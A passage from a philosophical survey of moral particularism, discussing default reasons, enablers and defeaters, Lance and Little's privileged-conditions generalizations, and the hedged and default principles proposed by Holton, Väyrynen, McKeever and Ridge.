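On that definition, there are no default reasons, because every reason needs at least one enabler. You have no reason to do something you cannot do, even if you promised to do it. Your ability to do it enables the reason without being part of it.

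McKeever and Ridge repair the definition on Dancy's behalf by distinguishing two kinds of enabler. A global enabler is a condition that must hold for a person to have any reason to do something, such as being able to do it. A local enabler is a condition on one kind of reason. For example, being part of an athletic achievement enables a certain pain to count in favour of an act. A default reason can then be defined as one that needs no local enablers. A promise might qualify, even though it gives you a reason only if you are able to keep it.

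They then argue that the repaired definition fails too, because the absence of a defeater is itself an enabler. They ask us to suppose, for the sake of argument, that exactly two facts can defeat pain as a reason against an act:

- the pain is part of achieving some excellence;
- the pain is part of a deserved punishment.

Pain needs a local enabler, so it is not a default reason, although this description makes it look like one that is switched on unless one of these two facts switches it off. On this description, pain counts against an act only if it is neither part of an excellence nor deserved. The reason is just that the act would hurt, but that reason would not exist without this further fact about the situation. The further fact also helps to explain why the reason exists. Someone who wrongly took the act to be a deserved punishment, and could not see why the pain counted against it,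 would understand once you told her that it was undeserved. The further fact is therefore an enabler, and it is local because it concerns pain in particular.

The argument also works in the other direction. If a joke is a reason to speak only when the audience will appreciate it, then a receptive audience is an enabler and an unreceptive audience is a defeater. Dancy accepts this half of the argument and calls it trivial. We could therefore describe the joke as a reason that arrives switched on and that an unreceptive audience switches off, or pain as a reason that arrives switched off and that the absence of both defeaters switches on. Each new description agrees with the original about every possible case.

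Real reasons presumably have many more than two defeaters, and McKeever and Ridge reply that the enabler is then a longer conjunction. Dancy might object that if the list of defeaters never ends, nobody can state the conjunction. But situations that contain a defeater would still differ from situations that don't, even if nobody could list every defeater.

If every reason that can be defeated needs a local enabler, then only reasons that nothing can defeat do without one. These are the invariable reasons that Ross believed in and Dancy rejects. The distinction between reasons that need enablers and reasons that don't was supposed to separate pain from shoelace colour, but it would fail to do so because both are variable reasons and both would need enablers.

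Dancy's best reply is probably that two descriptions can fit exactly the same cases while only one explains them. McKeever and Ridge use a generous standard, on which a fact is explanatory if the outcome depends on it and mentioning it can remove someone's puzzlement. On a stricter standard, the pain of a burn counts against causing it because it is pain, and the fact that nobody deserved it is true but doesn't explain why it counts. Dancy then needs to say why the absence of defeaters fails the stricter standard. Cullity's vineyard example suggests that we leave an absence out of an explanation when we had no reason to expect anything else. If that is why, the default status of pain depends on what is normal around us, but Dancy wanted it to depend on the nature of pain.

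He has also written, in a sentence Väyrynen quotes, that when a default reason does count "there is nothing to explain", and that we have something to explain only when it does not. Väyrynen thinks this is true, at most, of what we bother to say about familiar cases. There is usually an answer to why a promise gives a reason, perhaps one about fidelity or about a useful practice, even if nobody asks. A promise would then depend on something else for its force even when nothing interferes, so it would not be a reason by default. Pain is a better candidate than promising, because it is much less clear what further fact could make pain count.

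### Defaults in reasoning and conversation

The collapse argument concerns situations in which every relevant fact is settled, but people seldom know all of these facts. Two judges might both accept the toy theory with exactly two defeaters, and be told only that an act will cause pain. One concludes that there is a reason against the act, and will withdraw that conclusion if she learns that the pain is deserved. The other draws no conclusion until he hears that the pain is neither deserved nor part of an excellence. They agree about every fully described case, so they have the same view about which facts are reasons, but only the first treats pain as a default reason. This difference is real, and McKeever and Ridge's argument does not count against it. But it is a difference in how the judges reason, and the facts about pain may not support one way of reasoning over the other.

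Cullity says more about when the first judge's way of reasoning is appropriate. He calls enjoyment, need, promises and the fact that an act would be a lie "presumptive reasons", meaning that they are contributory reasons unless something undermines them. He thinks the virtues require us to recognize them. An honest person, for example, treats the fact that something would be a lie as a reason not to say it, unless a further fact removes that reason. Cullity thinks the case of the murderer at the door includes such a fact. We avoid deceiving people out of respect for their aims, and the murderer's aim deserves none, so there is no reason against lying for the victim's life to outweigh.

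Cullity also explains why presumptive reasons fail. Malicious enjoyment gives no reason because malice is opposed to another consideration that a good person recognizes, namely that people need our help. He does not accept holism about every reason, arguing that making others suffer for your own enjoyment always counts against an act. His view is therefore closer to Ross's than Dancy's is.

Väyrynen criticizes the connection Cullity makes between presumptive reasons and normality. Cullity says that a presumptive reason is enough to give us a reason in most circumstances, where the background is uncomplicated. Väyrynen describes a Nasty World, whose inhabitants are sadistic and deceitful by nature or upbringing, so they usually extract promises by fraud or force. If two of them did make an honest promise, it would still give a reason to keep it. As in our world, a promise there is a reason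 unless something undermines it. But something nearly always does, so an inhabitant who heard only that somebody had promised would not be entitled to presume that there was a reason. Whether a fact is a reason unless undermined is therefore a different question from whether we may assume that it counts, and the answer to the second depends on what the world is like. Väyrynen concludes that "defeasible reason" is a good enough name for the first idea and that calling it a "default" is likely to mislead.

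McKeever and Ridge offer particularists a more modest account, which they call pragmatic. If Sally's friends ask why Harry is upset, she can answer that he ran into Helen, if they all know about the divorce. In the same way, we can explain why an act is objectionable by saying that it would hurt someone, without adding that the pain is not part of an athletic feat, because everyone knows that such cases are rare. In this sense, pain is a default reason against an act when people can take it for granted that pain counts against acts unless there is some special story. Facts about shoelaces are not default reasons in ordinary conversation, because nobody takes it for granted that they count for or against acts.

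The pragmatic account distinguishes pain from shoelace colour only because of what is common in our world. McKeever and Ridge imagine rational creatures with hard shells like crabs, who are almost impossible to hurt from outside and who feel pain mainly when they exert themselves in sport. If they all agreed that pain of this kind counts in favour of a feat, they would probably not find it obvious that pain is by default a reason against anything. Similarly, if shoelace colour were often a reason somewhere, and everybody there knew it, it would be a default reason there. McKeever and Ridge avoid that result by denying that shoelace colour can ever itself be a reason, and Hicks thinks particularists can deny this too. Lance and Little would say that pain still counts against an act by default in the crab-like creatures' world, because what matters is how pain counts in privileged conditions,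 however rare those are.

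## Lance and Little: generalizations that hold in privileged conditions

Lance and Little think that "lying is wrong" and "pain is bad" are true in much the same way as "fish eggs develop into fish." That generalization is true even though, in many species, something eats or destroys most of the eggs before they can develop. Lance and Little developed this view in papers published between 2004 and 2008, and they explain its logic in one that Brendel and Jäger (2005) reprinted in *Contextualisms in Epistemology*.

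Lance and Little agree with Dancy that pain, lying and promising can count differently in different contexts. But they argue, against him, that a subject without generalizations would give us very little understanding, and that exceptions should lead us to revise our idea of what a generalization is. On their view, a defeasible generalization explains the cases it covers but implies nothing about how often they occur.

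### Neither statistics nor shorthand

Fish eggs do not usually develop into fish, so the claim that they do so "for the most part" is false if it means that they usually do. Lance and Little think that even true statistical claims of this kind explain little, because they only describe what tends to happen in our surroundings.

She might instead be speaking in shorthand. The full claim would then be that fish eggs develop into fish unless a turtle eats them, or someone irradiates them, or a laboratory replaces their DNA with a sheep's, and so on until no exceptions are left. A variant is that the generalization covers only cases within certain limits and has no exceptions there. Lance and Little accept that some generalizations work like this. But if "lying is wrong" covered only ordinary conversation, it would imply nothing about lying in a game of Diplomacy, not even that such a lie has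 any connection to wrongness.

Lance and Little explain their own proposal with soccer. Standard soccer has eleven players on each side, but small children play twenty against twenty without a goalkeeper, and friends in a park play three against three. These games probably outnumber standard ones. Nobody can say in advance which improvised games count as soccer, yet we understand the variants by comparing them with the standard game. Five-a-side soccer uses smaller goals because fewer players leave more open space, and full-size goals would lead to too much scoring for soccer. High scores, which are fine in basketball, are a problem here only because the eleven-a-side game is the standard.

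A defeasible generalization holds in privileged conditions, which reveal what kind of thing we are dealing with. We understand other conditions by how they differ from these.

### Striking a match underwater

The logic needs some care, because the obvious way to write it down fails. Philosophers use the term "possible world" for a complete way that things could be. Lance and Little pick out some worlds as privileged and write P(A) for "A is true in every privileged world". One might then analyse "matches light when struck" like this:

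P(every match that someone strikes lights)

Matches struck underwater are struck matches, so if this analysis were right, every match struck underwater would light in privileged conditions. This is true only because nobody strikes a match underwater in those conditions, and anyone who understands matches would say the opposite.

Lance and Little replace the simple "every match that" with a conditional about what would happen:

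P(for every match, if someone struck it, it would light)

To evaluate the claim that the match would light if struck, we start from a privileged world and go to the nearest worlds where someone strikes it. For a match struck underwater, we start from the same world but go to the nearest worlds where someone strikes it underwater. It doesn't light there, though it would if the water were full of liquid oxygen. All three claims can be true together, even though each added detail reverses the previous result. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, and claims about lying follow the same pattern.

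| Conditions | Striking a match | Telling a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | It lights. | That it is a lie counts against it. |
| A departure | Underwater, it does not light. | As a move in Diplomacy, it does not count against the act. |
| A further departure | In water full of liquid oxygen, it lights. | If a player says an opponent's child is hurt, to get him away from the board, it counts again. |

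The formula does not specify which worlds are privileged or which are nearest to them. Lance and Little think that judging how near a case is to the privileged ones takes knowledge of the subject. For example, five-a-side soccer with small goals is nearer to standard soccer than five-a-side with full-size goals, even though small goals are a further departure from the standard rules. Only someone who understands soccer knows that the difficulty of scoring matters more than the size of the goal.

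Lance and Little also imagine people who live in a watery Atlantis where matches never light. Every match there would still light in privileged conditions, and this is part of what makes it a match rather than a stick with a chemical tip. The Atlanteans would probably not bother to have a word for matches, but how often matches light affects only whether the concept is useful to them.

### Kinds of privilege

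Conditions can be privileged in more than one way. Some are privileged because they help to classify a thing. A chair is something to sit on, although some ornamental chairs are too frail for that. You need to know about chairs for sitting on to understand what an ornamental chair is, but not the other way around. Irony depends on literal speech in the same way. Even if everyone in a society talked like Oscar Wilde and spoke ironically more often than not, they would still understand an ironic remark through the literal meaning of its words.

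Other conditions are privileged because our beliefs about the exceptions get their justification from them. If a cup looks red to you, that normally justifies you in believing it is red, but it may not in a hall of holograms. You can know you are in such a hall only because you or someone else could at some point trust what you saw. Similarly, a driver who knows that objects in the mirror are closer than they appear learned this by looking at things without the mirror. An exception need not be a misfortune, since the driver can judge distances just as well in the mirror once she has learned to adjust.

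In ethics, only some departures from privileged conditions mean that something has gone wrong. In a 2006 paper that McKeever and Ridge discuss, Lance and Little suggest that killing counts against an act unless something is morally amiss. A justified killing in self-defence would then be an exception that arises because something has already gone wrong. A game of Diplomacy among friends departs from the conditions in which lying is wrong, but that does not make it a worse situation.

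Lance and Little separate the question of what holds in privileged conditions from the question of what one may assume. They reserve the word "default" for an assumption that a person is entitled to make in her circumstances until she has evidence against it. If someone across the room looks like your friend Jones, you may normally assume that it is Jones. You may not assume this at a party where everyone has to come in a convincing disguise, because Jones would be disguised as someone else. Appearances are still defeasibly trustworthy at the party, because they are trustworthy in privileged conditions, but they no longer give you a default. Likewise, a promise in Väyrynen's Nasty World gives a defeasible reason but not a default.

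### The explanatory asymmetry

Lance and Little credit Elijah Millgram with their example of pain that counts in favour of an athletic feat, and McNaughton with the example of Diplomacy. Someone who has never heard of marathons can understand why it is bad to burn a person. But to see why running through pain is admirable, they have to know that people have reason to avoid pain, since enduring it would be no achievement if people welcomed it.

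They say the same of Diplomacy. We can understand why an ordinary lie is wrong without thinking about when lying is acceptable. But to understand why a lie in Diplomacy is acceptable, we have to see the players as people who have agreed to suspend a rule that normally protects them. The explanatory asymmetry is that we have to understand the exceptional case through the ordinary one, but not the reverse. Lance and Little say that the exceptional case carries a "trace" of the ordinary one. They mean that a lie in Diplomacy is still the kind of act that is wrong in privileged conditions, and that we need to know this to understand why it is not wrong in the game. They don't mean that it is still slightly wrong.

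This asymmetry cannot come from how often lies are harmless. If people spent most of their waking hours playing Diplomacy, most lies would be harmless, but the players would still need to have agreed to the game.

### Knowing what a departure changes

Lance and Little regard understanding a defeasible generalization as a skill. A person who has it can recognize a standard case, tell whether another case is an acceptable departure from it, and see what follows from how that case departs. In their view, a wise person may be unable to list every exception, but she can recognize one when she meets it.

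Most of the skill lies in working out what follows from a departure. The soccer player who reduces the number of players also knows to shrink the goals. Someone who understands why lying is acceptable in Diplomacy knows that the agreement covers lies about troop movements but not lies about an opponent's family. She also sees that it would be unfair to deceive a newcomer who thinks promises in the game are binding. A person who had only memorized "lying is wrong, except in Diplomacy" would get both cases wrong.

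Lance and Little compare this with a passage in Wittgenstein about chess. If the rules required players to draw lots with the kings before the game, or to turn each piece round three times before moving it, we would be surprised and wonder what the rule was for. So we have some sense of the point of chess beyond its list of rules. But we could not have formed that sense without playing, and nobody has turned it into a theory that determines correct play. The skill resembles McDowell's sensitivity to what a situation requires, but Lance and Little think a person exercises it in applying generalizations, while McDowell thought she could do without them.

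### How this differs from Ross

Lance and Little, like Ross, compare his prima facie duties to physical forces. Moving bodies don't always travel in straight lines, so Newton's law of inertia can be read as describing a tendency that is always present. Similarly, Ross holds that a promise still counts when another consideration outweighs it.

Lance and Little deny that this covers every exception. On their view, the reason itself can be absent or can count in the opposite direction. Pain is the clearest example, because the duty not to injure people is one of Ross's basic duties. He would have to say that a marathon runner's pain counts against running but is outweighed by the achievement. A patient would switch to a painless injection, but a runner might refuse a drug that removed all the strain, because finishing would then be less of a feat. This suggests that the runner's pain doesn't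 count against running. Ross could reply that the runner values the difficulty, not the pain. This reply has some force for a marathon, since the two are hard to separate.

The difference is less obvious for lying, because Ross can agree that a move in the game Diplomacy is no worse for being a lie. But he explains this by exceptionless principles about breach of faith and injury. Lance and Little discuss a similar proposal, that fidelity always counts in favour of an act and that honesty is only sometimes a form of fidelity. They claim that "lying is wrong" can explain why a lie was wrong whether or not anyone ever finds an exceptionless principle, though they don't claim to have shown that none exists.

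Tsu attributes to Lance and Little a view much closer to Ross's. He quotes a sentence from their 2006 paper *Defending Moral Particularism* according to which lying may sometimes be justified "but it is always wrong-making", and he takes this to be what they mean by "other things being equal, lying is wrong". He objects that in the card game Bluffing a lie is not wrong-making at all. But Lance and Little have made the same point about Diplomacy since 2004, when they listed it among the cases where lying is not even prima facie wrong. They also presented the appeal to constant forces as a rival to their own account. McKeever and Ridge, who are also critics, read them as holding that in Diplomacy the fact that a move involves lying is no reason against it. So the quoted sentence most likely describes the constant-force reading, and it cannot be their general view.

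Lance and Little do hold a similar-sounding claim, that every lie, including a lie in Bluffing, is the kind of act that is wrong-making in privileged conditions. This claim has no exceptions, but it doesn't imply that every lie is wrong-making where it occurs, just as the fact that every match would light in privileged conditions doesn't imply that a wet one will light now. Tsu's example refutes only the claim that every lie counts against the act, which Lance and Little also reject. His other objections don't depend on attributing that claim to them.

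### Is "privileged" trivial or arbitrary?

Tsu objects to comparing lies to fish eggs because a lie cannot be isolated in a laboratory. A biologist can put fish eggs in a tank, away from predators and pollution, and watch them become fish. This shows that they have a nature that other things normally interfere with. But every lie has a liar, a motive, a hearer and consequences, any of which can affect whether the lie is wrong. Tsu argues that if we took all of these away, nothing would be left to examine.

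He is right that every lie has a context, but fish eggs are always in some environment too. The tank supplies water, oxygen and a suitable temperature, and the biologist could just as easily build one in which no egg developed. She chooses the first tank because she already knows which conditions are normal for a fish egg. Lance and Little likewise need only contexts in which lying counts against an act, such as an ordinary lie to a colleague, and a reason to treat those contexts as the standard.

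Tsu argues that they cannot supply such a reason. If "privileged conditions" means the conditions in which lying is wrong, then "in privileged conditions, lying is wrong" is trivially true. If it means the conditions that reveal the nature of lying, we first need to know that lying has such a nature. Lance and Little concede in the 2004 paper that the generalization would explain nothing if we could recognize privileged conditions only by checking whether it held there. They reply that experience gives us a partial grasp of what is normal, and that this grasp is independent enough of our judgments about particular cases to correct them, even though we could not write it out as a theory.

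They say little about how this grasp works, but Diplomacy gives some idea of it. Someone who understands that lying is different in Diplomacy because of the players' agreement can tell, before considering any particular lie, that the same will hold in poker but not in a negotiation over a house, unless both sides have agreed to treat it as a game. These judgments are not trivial, because they could turn out to be wrong.

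Tsu also thinks that the choice of privileged conditions is arbitrary. Lance and Little say that someone who grasps the concept of a match will generally succeed in lighting matches and won't waste them when they can't light. Tsu replies that a person could do all this while regarding wet conditions as the privileged ones. An Atlantean visiting the Australian outback can think of it as an abnormal place where matches light, and strike them there just as successfully. If behaviour fits either choice, we could equally treat the conditions in which lying is right as privileged.

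The Atlantean shows that successful behaviour cannot settle which conditions are privileged, but the choice also affects which facts explain which others. If she treats not lighting as the standard, she has to explain why people coat the tips with a chemical that burns and keep the box dry, both of which make sense if matches are for lighting. Similarly, the players' agreement explains why lying is acceptable in Diplomacy, but no such agreement made lying wrong outside the game. So the choice is not arbitrary where the explanation runs in only one direction. This reply works best for matches, because people make them for a purpose. The same isn't true of lying, so in ethics much more depends on whether the asymmetry is real.

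Lance and Little suggest in one of their 2006 papers that the goals of a discipline determine which possible worlds matter to its generalizations. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange 2002) makes a similar proposal about science and argues that a law need not correspond to an exceptionless regularity. McKeever and Ridge discuss Lange's example of the "area law" of biogeography, according to which larger islands have more species. Biogeographers need the law to hold in a world where Montserrat is half its size, but not in one where the Moon never formed, because that is outside their subject.

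McKeever and Ridge doubt that this helps in ethics. They argue that if an exception lies outside the concerns of moral theory, moral theory may ignore it, and a utilitarian could then dismiss every counterexample as outside moral theory. But Lance and Little do account for the exceptions, since the conditional in their formula specifies what happens in the exceptional worlds given what holds in the privileged ones. McKeever and Ridge also make an objection that is harder to answer, which is that any reason at all is reliable in some set of worlds, namely those in which all its enablers are present and all its defeaters are absent. Even shoelace colour, if it were ever a reason, would be reliable in such a set. Privilege must therefore involve more than reliability in a suitable set of worlds, and the best candidate for the additional requirement is again the asymmetry.

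### Does the asymmetry amount to anything?

McKeever and Ridge think there is a real asymmetry in some cases. They illustrate it with retributive punishment, without endorsing it. A retributivist thinks that pain can count in favour of a punishment, though it counts against other acts. We can understand this view only if we know that pain is normally something to avoid, since otherwise inflicting it would not be punishment. But people who reject retribution can easily understand why pain is bad.

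Lance and Little argue that the asymmetry is trivial where a reason merely disappears, as the reason against lying does in the game Diplomacy. To understand why something is not a reason in one situation, we always need some idea of how it could be a reason in another. This holds for every defeasible reason, so it is not special to lying.

McKeever and Ridge's argument seems too quick. It does apply to a funny joke told to people who don't speak the language. The joke's being funny is no reason to tell it to them, and we need to know that funny jokes are usually worth telling to find this worth explaining. But that knowledge only helps explain why we noticed an exception. The listeners' ignorance of the language has nothing to do with the value of jokes, since they couldn't follow a weather report either. In Diplomacy, the reason not to lie is removed by an agreement to put up with being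 lied to, and people have a use for such an agreement only if lying would otherwise wrong them. The ordinary wrongness of lying therefore helps explain the defeater itself, so the argument largely doesn't apply to Diplomacy.

Dancy objects that one need not know the rule to understand the exception. He grants that one must know the rule to see that a case is exceptional, but thinks this is too obvious to be interesting. If Lance and Little mean that nobody could understand the case itself without the rule, he thinks they ask too much. McKeever and Ridge defend Lance and Little against this dilemma. They point out that someone who does not know that pain is normally to be avoided cannot understand the retributivist's view of pain, and that this is neither obvious in advance nor too much to ask.

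Dancy's point is more plausible for Diplomacy. Imagine a child who has only ever heard of lying as a move in the game. She knows that lying is allowed, just as she knows that moving a fleet is allowed, and in one sense she fully understands the permission. But she could not explain why the players had to agree to it, or why she may not lie in the same way to her grandmother, who is only watching. So Dancy is right that she can reach the verdict without the rule, but she would need the rule to explain it. Correct verdicts about both kinds of lie, whether from a child or a neural network, are therefore not enough to show that the asymmetry is present.

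The remaining objection is more serious. Lance and Little wanted to separate central considerations such as pain and promising from peripheral ones such as shoelace colour, to answer the charge that holism treats them all alike. McKeever and Ridge argue that the asymmetry does not separate the two kinds correctly. Pleasure is surely central, and many holists think that a sadist's pleasure counts against an act. To understand why, we need to know only that taking pleasure in something is a way of endorsing it, and that nobody should endorse another person's pain. A puritan who thought that pleasure never counts in favour of anything could understand this. Pleasure would then be a central reason that reverses without showing the asymmetry. McKeever and Ridge add that a peripheral consideration like shoelace colour, if it could be a reason at all, might show the asymmetry.

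Lance and Little can answer that asymmetry is only one kind of privilege. Perhaps pleasure counts in favour of an act when things are morally as they should be, and sadism is a case where they are not. Pleasure could then remain a central reason. But the theory would use different tests for different considerations, and McKeever and Ridge already doubt that the kinds of privilege have enough in common to form a single category. Lance and Little say that shoelace colour can count in various ways but counts in none of them defeasibly. McKeever and Ridge note that this fits badly with another remark in the same paper, that whatever counts as a reason also has some defeasible moral import. The two remarks would be consistent if shoelace colour mattered only through something else, such as a promise to wear red laces. But then shoelace colour would never itself be a reason, which is McKeever and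 Ridge's own solution.

So the asymmetry still describes how we understand certain exceptions, including pain in punishment and probably lying in Diplomacy. It does not provide a general test for which considerations are central to morality, and it does not rule out exceptionless principles. Nikola Kompa, whose comments on the 2004 paper appear in Brendel and Jäger's volume, allows that defeasible generalizations may be useful for classifying things. She argues that someone who accepts holism about evidence can still believe in principles of another kind, even if those principles are too complex for anyone to spell out.

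### Moral principles as generics

Linguists call "tigers are striped" a generic, a generalization about a kind that contains no word such as "all" or "most". In 2024 Ravi Thakral proposed that moral principles are generics too. Generics allow exceptions without indicating how many. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only adult females do, and "ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although only about one tick in a hundred carries it. Yet "books are paperbacks" sounds false, although most books are. "Tigers are striped" doesn't answer the question of how many tigers are striped, and Thakral points out that "stealing is wrong" doesn't answer the question of how many thefts are wrong either.

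Thakral concludes that we should be cautious in reasoning from moral principles. Someone who knows only that mosquitoes carry West Nile virus should not infer that the mosquito on her arm carries it. If we feel entitled to infer that a particular frog jumps, he thinks this is because we know how common jumping is among frogs, not because of the generic. Similarly, "lying is wrong" would by itself give us little support for a judgment about a particular lie. He still thinks that moral generics can explain why acts are wrong, and that they help children learn morality.

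Much of this is compatible with Lance and Little. They also deny that a defeasible generalization shows how common anything is, and we shouldn't infer from "fish eggs develop into fish" that a particular egg will survive. But generics are more varied than Lance and Little's generalizations. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, give the example "cardinals are bright red", which is true although only the adult males are. A female cardinal isn't abnormal, and we can understand her colour without knowing about the males. If Lance and Little are right, a lie in Diplomacy is different, because we understand it through ordinary lies. Thakral regards the variety of generics as an advantage, since moral principles vary too. But someone can know that "lying is wrong" is a generic without knowing whether its exceptions are like female cardinals or like five-a-side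 soccer.

Generics may also help explain why exceptionless principles attract people. In one study that Lerner and Leslie describe, three-year-olds agreed that all books have colour pictures as often as they agreed that books have colour pictures. They understood the word "all", since they could usually say correctly whether all the crayons in front of them were in a box. In another study, four-year-olds saw a picture of eight imaginary animals called gorps, six with curly hair and two without. In 21 per cent of trials the children agreed that all of *these* gorps had curly hair, but in 51 per cent they agreed that all gorps do, with the two counterexamples still in front of them. When asked about all gorps, they seem to have answered the easier question of whether gorps have curly hair.

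Lerner and Leslie argue that adults make the same mistake about morality. People find "lying is always wrong" plausible because they confuse it with "lying is wrong", which is true. The studies of children support this only indirectly, because they concerned books and invented animals, and the adults who took part did not make the mistake. Lerner and Leslie expect that adults sometimes do make it when the task is more demanding. If they are right, their argument weakens the claim by Audi and others that we can know some general moral principles just by understanding them. The argument would not affect someone who accepts an exceptionless principle because that principle explains our judgments about particular cases better than any principle with exceptions.

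## Generalists: defaults that can be written out

Lance and Little leave the exceptions to "lying is wrong" open-ended and trust a skilled person to recognize them. Some generalists agree that lying counts against an act in some contexts and not in others, but think the variation can be written down. The simplest way is to list the exceptions. Brad Hooker proposed that lying counts against an act, except perhaps when people have agreed to try to deceive one another, as in games of bluff. Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, objects that even if this principle is true, it doesn't explain why some conditions are on the list and others are not. Richard Holton, Väyrynen, McKeever and Ridge, and the logician John Horty have each proposed something more systematic than a list.

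### Holton: "and that's it"

Holton suggested in 2002 that we read a moral principle as ending with the clause "and that's it". The clause means that no further relevant fact supersedes the principle. Three principles of this kind cover the familiar lies:

- If an act is a lie, and that's it, the act is wrong.
- If an act is a lie that saves an innocent person's life, and that's it, the act is not wrong.
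- If an act is a lie between players who have agreed to a game of deceit, and that's it, the act is not wrong.

An ordinary lie to a colleague is wrong because it is a lie and no further fact changes the verdict. In the lie to the murderer, the rescue of the victim is a further relevant fact. It makes "that's it" false, so the lie is not a counterexample. In Diplomacy, the players' agreement also makes that clause false. If, to get an opponent away from the board, a player lies that the opponent's child is hurt, the subject of the lie is relevant too, so we need a fourth principle for lies of that sort. None of the principles has exceptions, because any apparent exception makes the principle's last clause false.

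The clause has content, unlike "except when it isn't", because Holton's principle would be false if a lie with nothing else to be said for or against it were permissible. But someone who knows only the principle about lies can't tell which further facts would supersede it. She would need the other principles too, and Holton thinks there is no end to them. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, describes him as a "principled particularist", who believes in moral principles but denies that any finite number of them covers morality. On this view, we can write down the principle for any given case, but we can't write a complete list.

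Holton's clause also treats the lie to the murderer and the lie in Diplomacy alike. Cullity and Holton separate the question of whether principles link verdicts to other facts from the question of whether a reason in one situation must be a reason in another. The clause concerns the first question. It covers the fact that the rescue and the players' agreement each overturn the verdict that the lie is wrong, but not the fact that the rescue outweighs a reason while the agreement removes one. It also doesn't explain why an agreement can overturn the verdict when the colour of the players' shoelaces can't. Väyrynen makes this complaint about both Holton's and Hooker's principles.

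### Väyrynen: naming the basis

Suppose my friend Baldrick is very fond of turnips, and I have one. My reason for giving it to him is that he is my friend and likes turnips. Väyrynen distinguishes this reason from whatever explains why it is a reason, which he calls its "basis". He argues that every moral reason has a basis. He admits that he can't prove this, but points out that we expect the same of other reasons. Evidence, for example, is a reason for a belief because it makes the belief more likely to be true, or stands in some similar relation to it.

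The basis for keeping a promise might be that doing so helps sustain a useful institution, or that it respects the expectations one has created. Either basis explains why a promise obtained by manipulation gives no reason to keep it. On the first basis, if it did give a reason, manipulators could use promising to create duties for their victims, which would tend to undermine the institution. On the second, nobody owes a manipulator anything because of expectations he engineered. A principle that refers to the basis therefore needs no separate list of exceptions.

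Väyrynen calls such a principle "hedged". In his general formula, F is a feature such as being a promise or a lie, and M is a moral property such as being wrong:

Necessarily, anything that is F is M because it is F, provided that it stands in the designated relation for F and M.

The "designated relation" is whatever forms the basis of the reason. The principle for lying is that a lie is wrong, insofar as it is a lie, provided it has the feature that makes lying wrong. Moral theory has to identify that feature. Suppose it is the betrayal of trust that the hearer is entitled to place in the speaker. An ordinary lie to a colleague betrays such trust, so its being a lie counts against it. A lie about troop movements in Diplomacy does not betray such trust, because the players have given up their entitlement to it. They gave it up only for the game, so a lie about an opponent's child is still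 a betrayal. The principle gives the right result for all three lies without mentioning games.

The result for the murderer depends on what the basis is. If lying is wrong because it betrays a trust to which the hearer is entitled, the murderer presumably has no such entitlement, so the fact that the act is a lie doesn't count against it at all. If lying is wrong because it bypasses the hearer's will, that fact still counts against the act, but the victim's life outweighs it. Lance and Little and their opponents have this same disagreement about the Nazi guard. The hedged principle doesn't settle the disagreement, but it does show that the dispute is over the basis.

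Väyrynen notes that Lance and Little's generalizations are structured much like his, but use privileged conditions where his use the basis. Lance and Little explain the lie in Diplomacy by how it departs from an ordinary lie. Väyrynen's version has the advantage that he can also ask why the ordinary lie is wrong, and he expects one answer to explain both cases.

Väyrynen uses this to strengthen his reply to Dancy's charge that principles would be cosmic accidents. Luck egalitarians think we have reason to reduce an inequality only if the people who are worse off did not become so through their own fault or choice. They regard undeserved inequality as unfair, and fairness is the basis of the reason. Väyrynen argues that if no such basis explained why inequality matters, inequality would give us no reason to reduce it, even in the cases where luck egalitarians think it does. The reason therefore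 exists only if the principle is true. Dancy can still deny that every reason has such a general basis. Väyrynen concedes that particularists can accept that reasons have bases, and he supports the claim that these bases are general with examples and the lack of a better account.

A hedged principle is open to challenge once it states why lying counts against an act. If the reason is that lying betrays a trust, then the betrayal counts against telling a patient a comforting lie even when the lie does her no harm, and someone could reject the principle for that reason. The general formula, "Lying counts against an act when it has whatever makes lying count," is hardly informative, and one might object that this makes the hedge empty, but the formula is only meant to show the form a principle takes.

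A moral generalization may also have more than one basis. Ross gave two for the wrongness of lying, injury and the breach of an implicit promise. Väyrynen discusses a similar case, in which killing is wrong sometimes because it frustrates the victim's interests and sometimes because it violates her dignity. He replies that there may be two true principles about killing, or that one consideration may make killing wrong while the other only makes it worse. Two or three bases are no problem for his view, but if the number kept growing, the view would be hard to distinguish from Holton's.

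In his 2023 survey, Väyrynen reports a different difficulty that Selim Berker has raised for the explanatory role of principles. If a principle is just a true statement about every act of some kind, the betrayal of trust fully explains why a particular lie was wrong, and the principle only summarizes many such explanations. Väyrynen leaves open what further role a principle could have. But someone could still write out even a summary of this sort.

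To apply the principle, one must judge whether a hearer is entitled to the truth, which is already a moral question. Väyrynen accepts this and denies that generalism requires principles in non-moral terms, so his hedged principles may fall short of codification in one sense of the word. He thinks even a partial grasp of an ideal such as fairness can help a person recognize exceptions she has not met before.

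### McKeever and Ridge: what a wise person must be able to check

McKeever and Ridge start from moral knowledge. If you know that a certain lie to a colleague was wrong, you must have noticed the facts that made it wrong, and since human beings can notice only so much, there can't have been many of them. One could in principle list them. Leibowitz (2008), in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, reconstructs the kind of principle that McKeever and Ridge derive from such a list, which they call a default principle. Applied to the lie, an act is wrong if it meets these conditions:

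- It is a lie to someone who relies on what you tell him.
- Nothing in the situation explains why this would fail to count against it.
- No other moral reasons are present.

The lie to the colleague meets all of the principle's conditions. In Diplomacy, the players' agreement explains why lying doesn't count against the act. At the murderer's door, on the usual reading, lying does count against the act, but the victim's life is another moral reason. The principle implies nothing about either case, so we need further principles to judge them. But its separate conditions distinguish a defeater from an outweighing reason, which Holton's single clause does not.

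So far the principle states general conditions without listing the exceptions. McKeever and Ridge argue from practical wisdom that a list is possible. A practically wise person can tell right from wrong in new circumstances if she has all the information about them. To do this, she has to check which facts are reasons and whether anything defeats them. Nobody could do that if the possible reasons and defeaters were endless, or even very numerous. McKeever and Ridge conclude that there is a finite and fairly small number of each, so in principle one could write them all down.

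Schroeder doubts that anyone has to grant McKeever and Ridge that a person could judge correctly in every completely new set of circumstances. Particularists are not moral sceptics, so they must admit that people know some moral truths, but the claim about new circumstances doesn't follow. A person may be reliable about the lies that people in her society tell and have no idea what to think about lying to a being that can read half her thoughts. Schroeder allows that McKeever and Ridge have a stronger argument when they appeal to fiction. Readers do seem to judge characters in situations unlike any they have been in, although this shows only that wisdom extends somewhat beyond experience.

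His other objection seems to me stronger in its effect on the argument, because it grants that the wise person exists.

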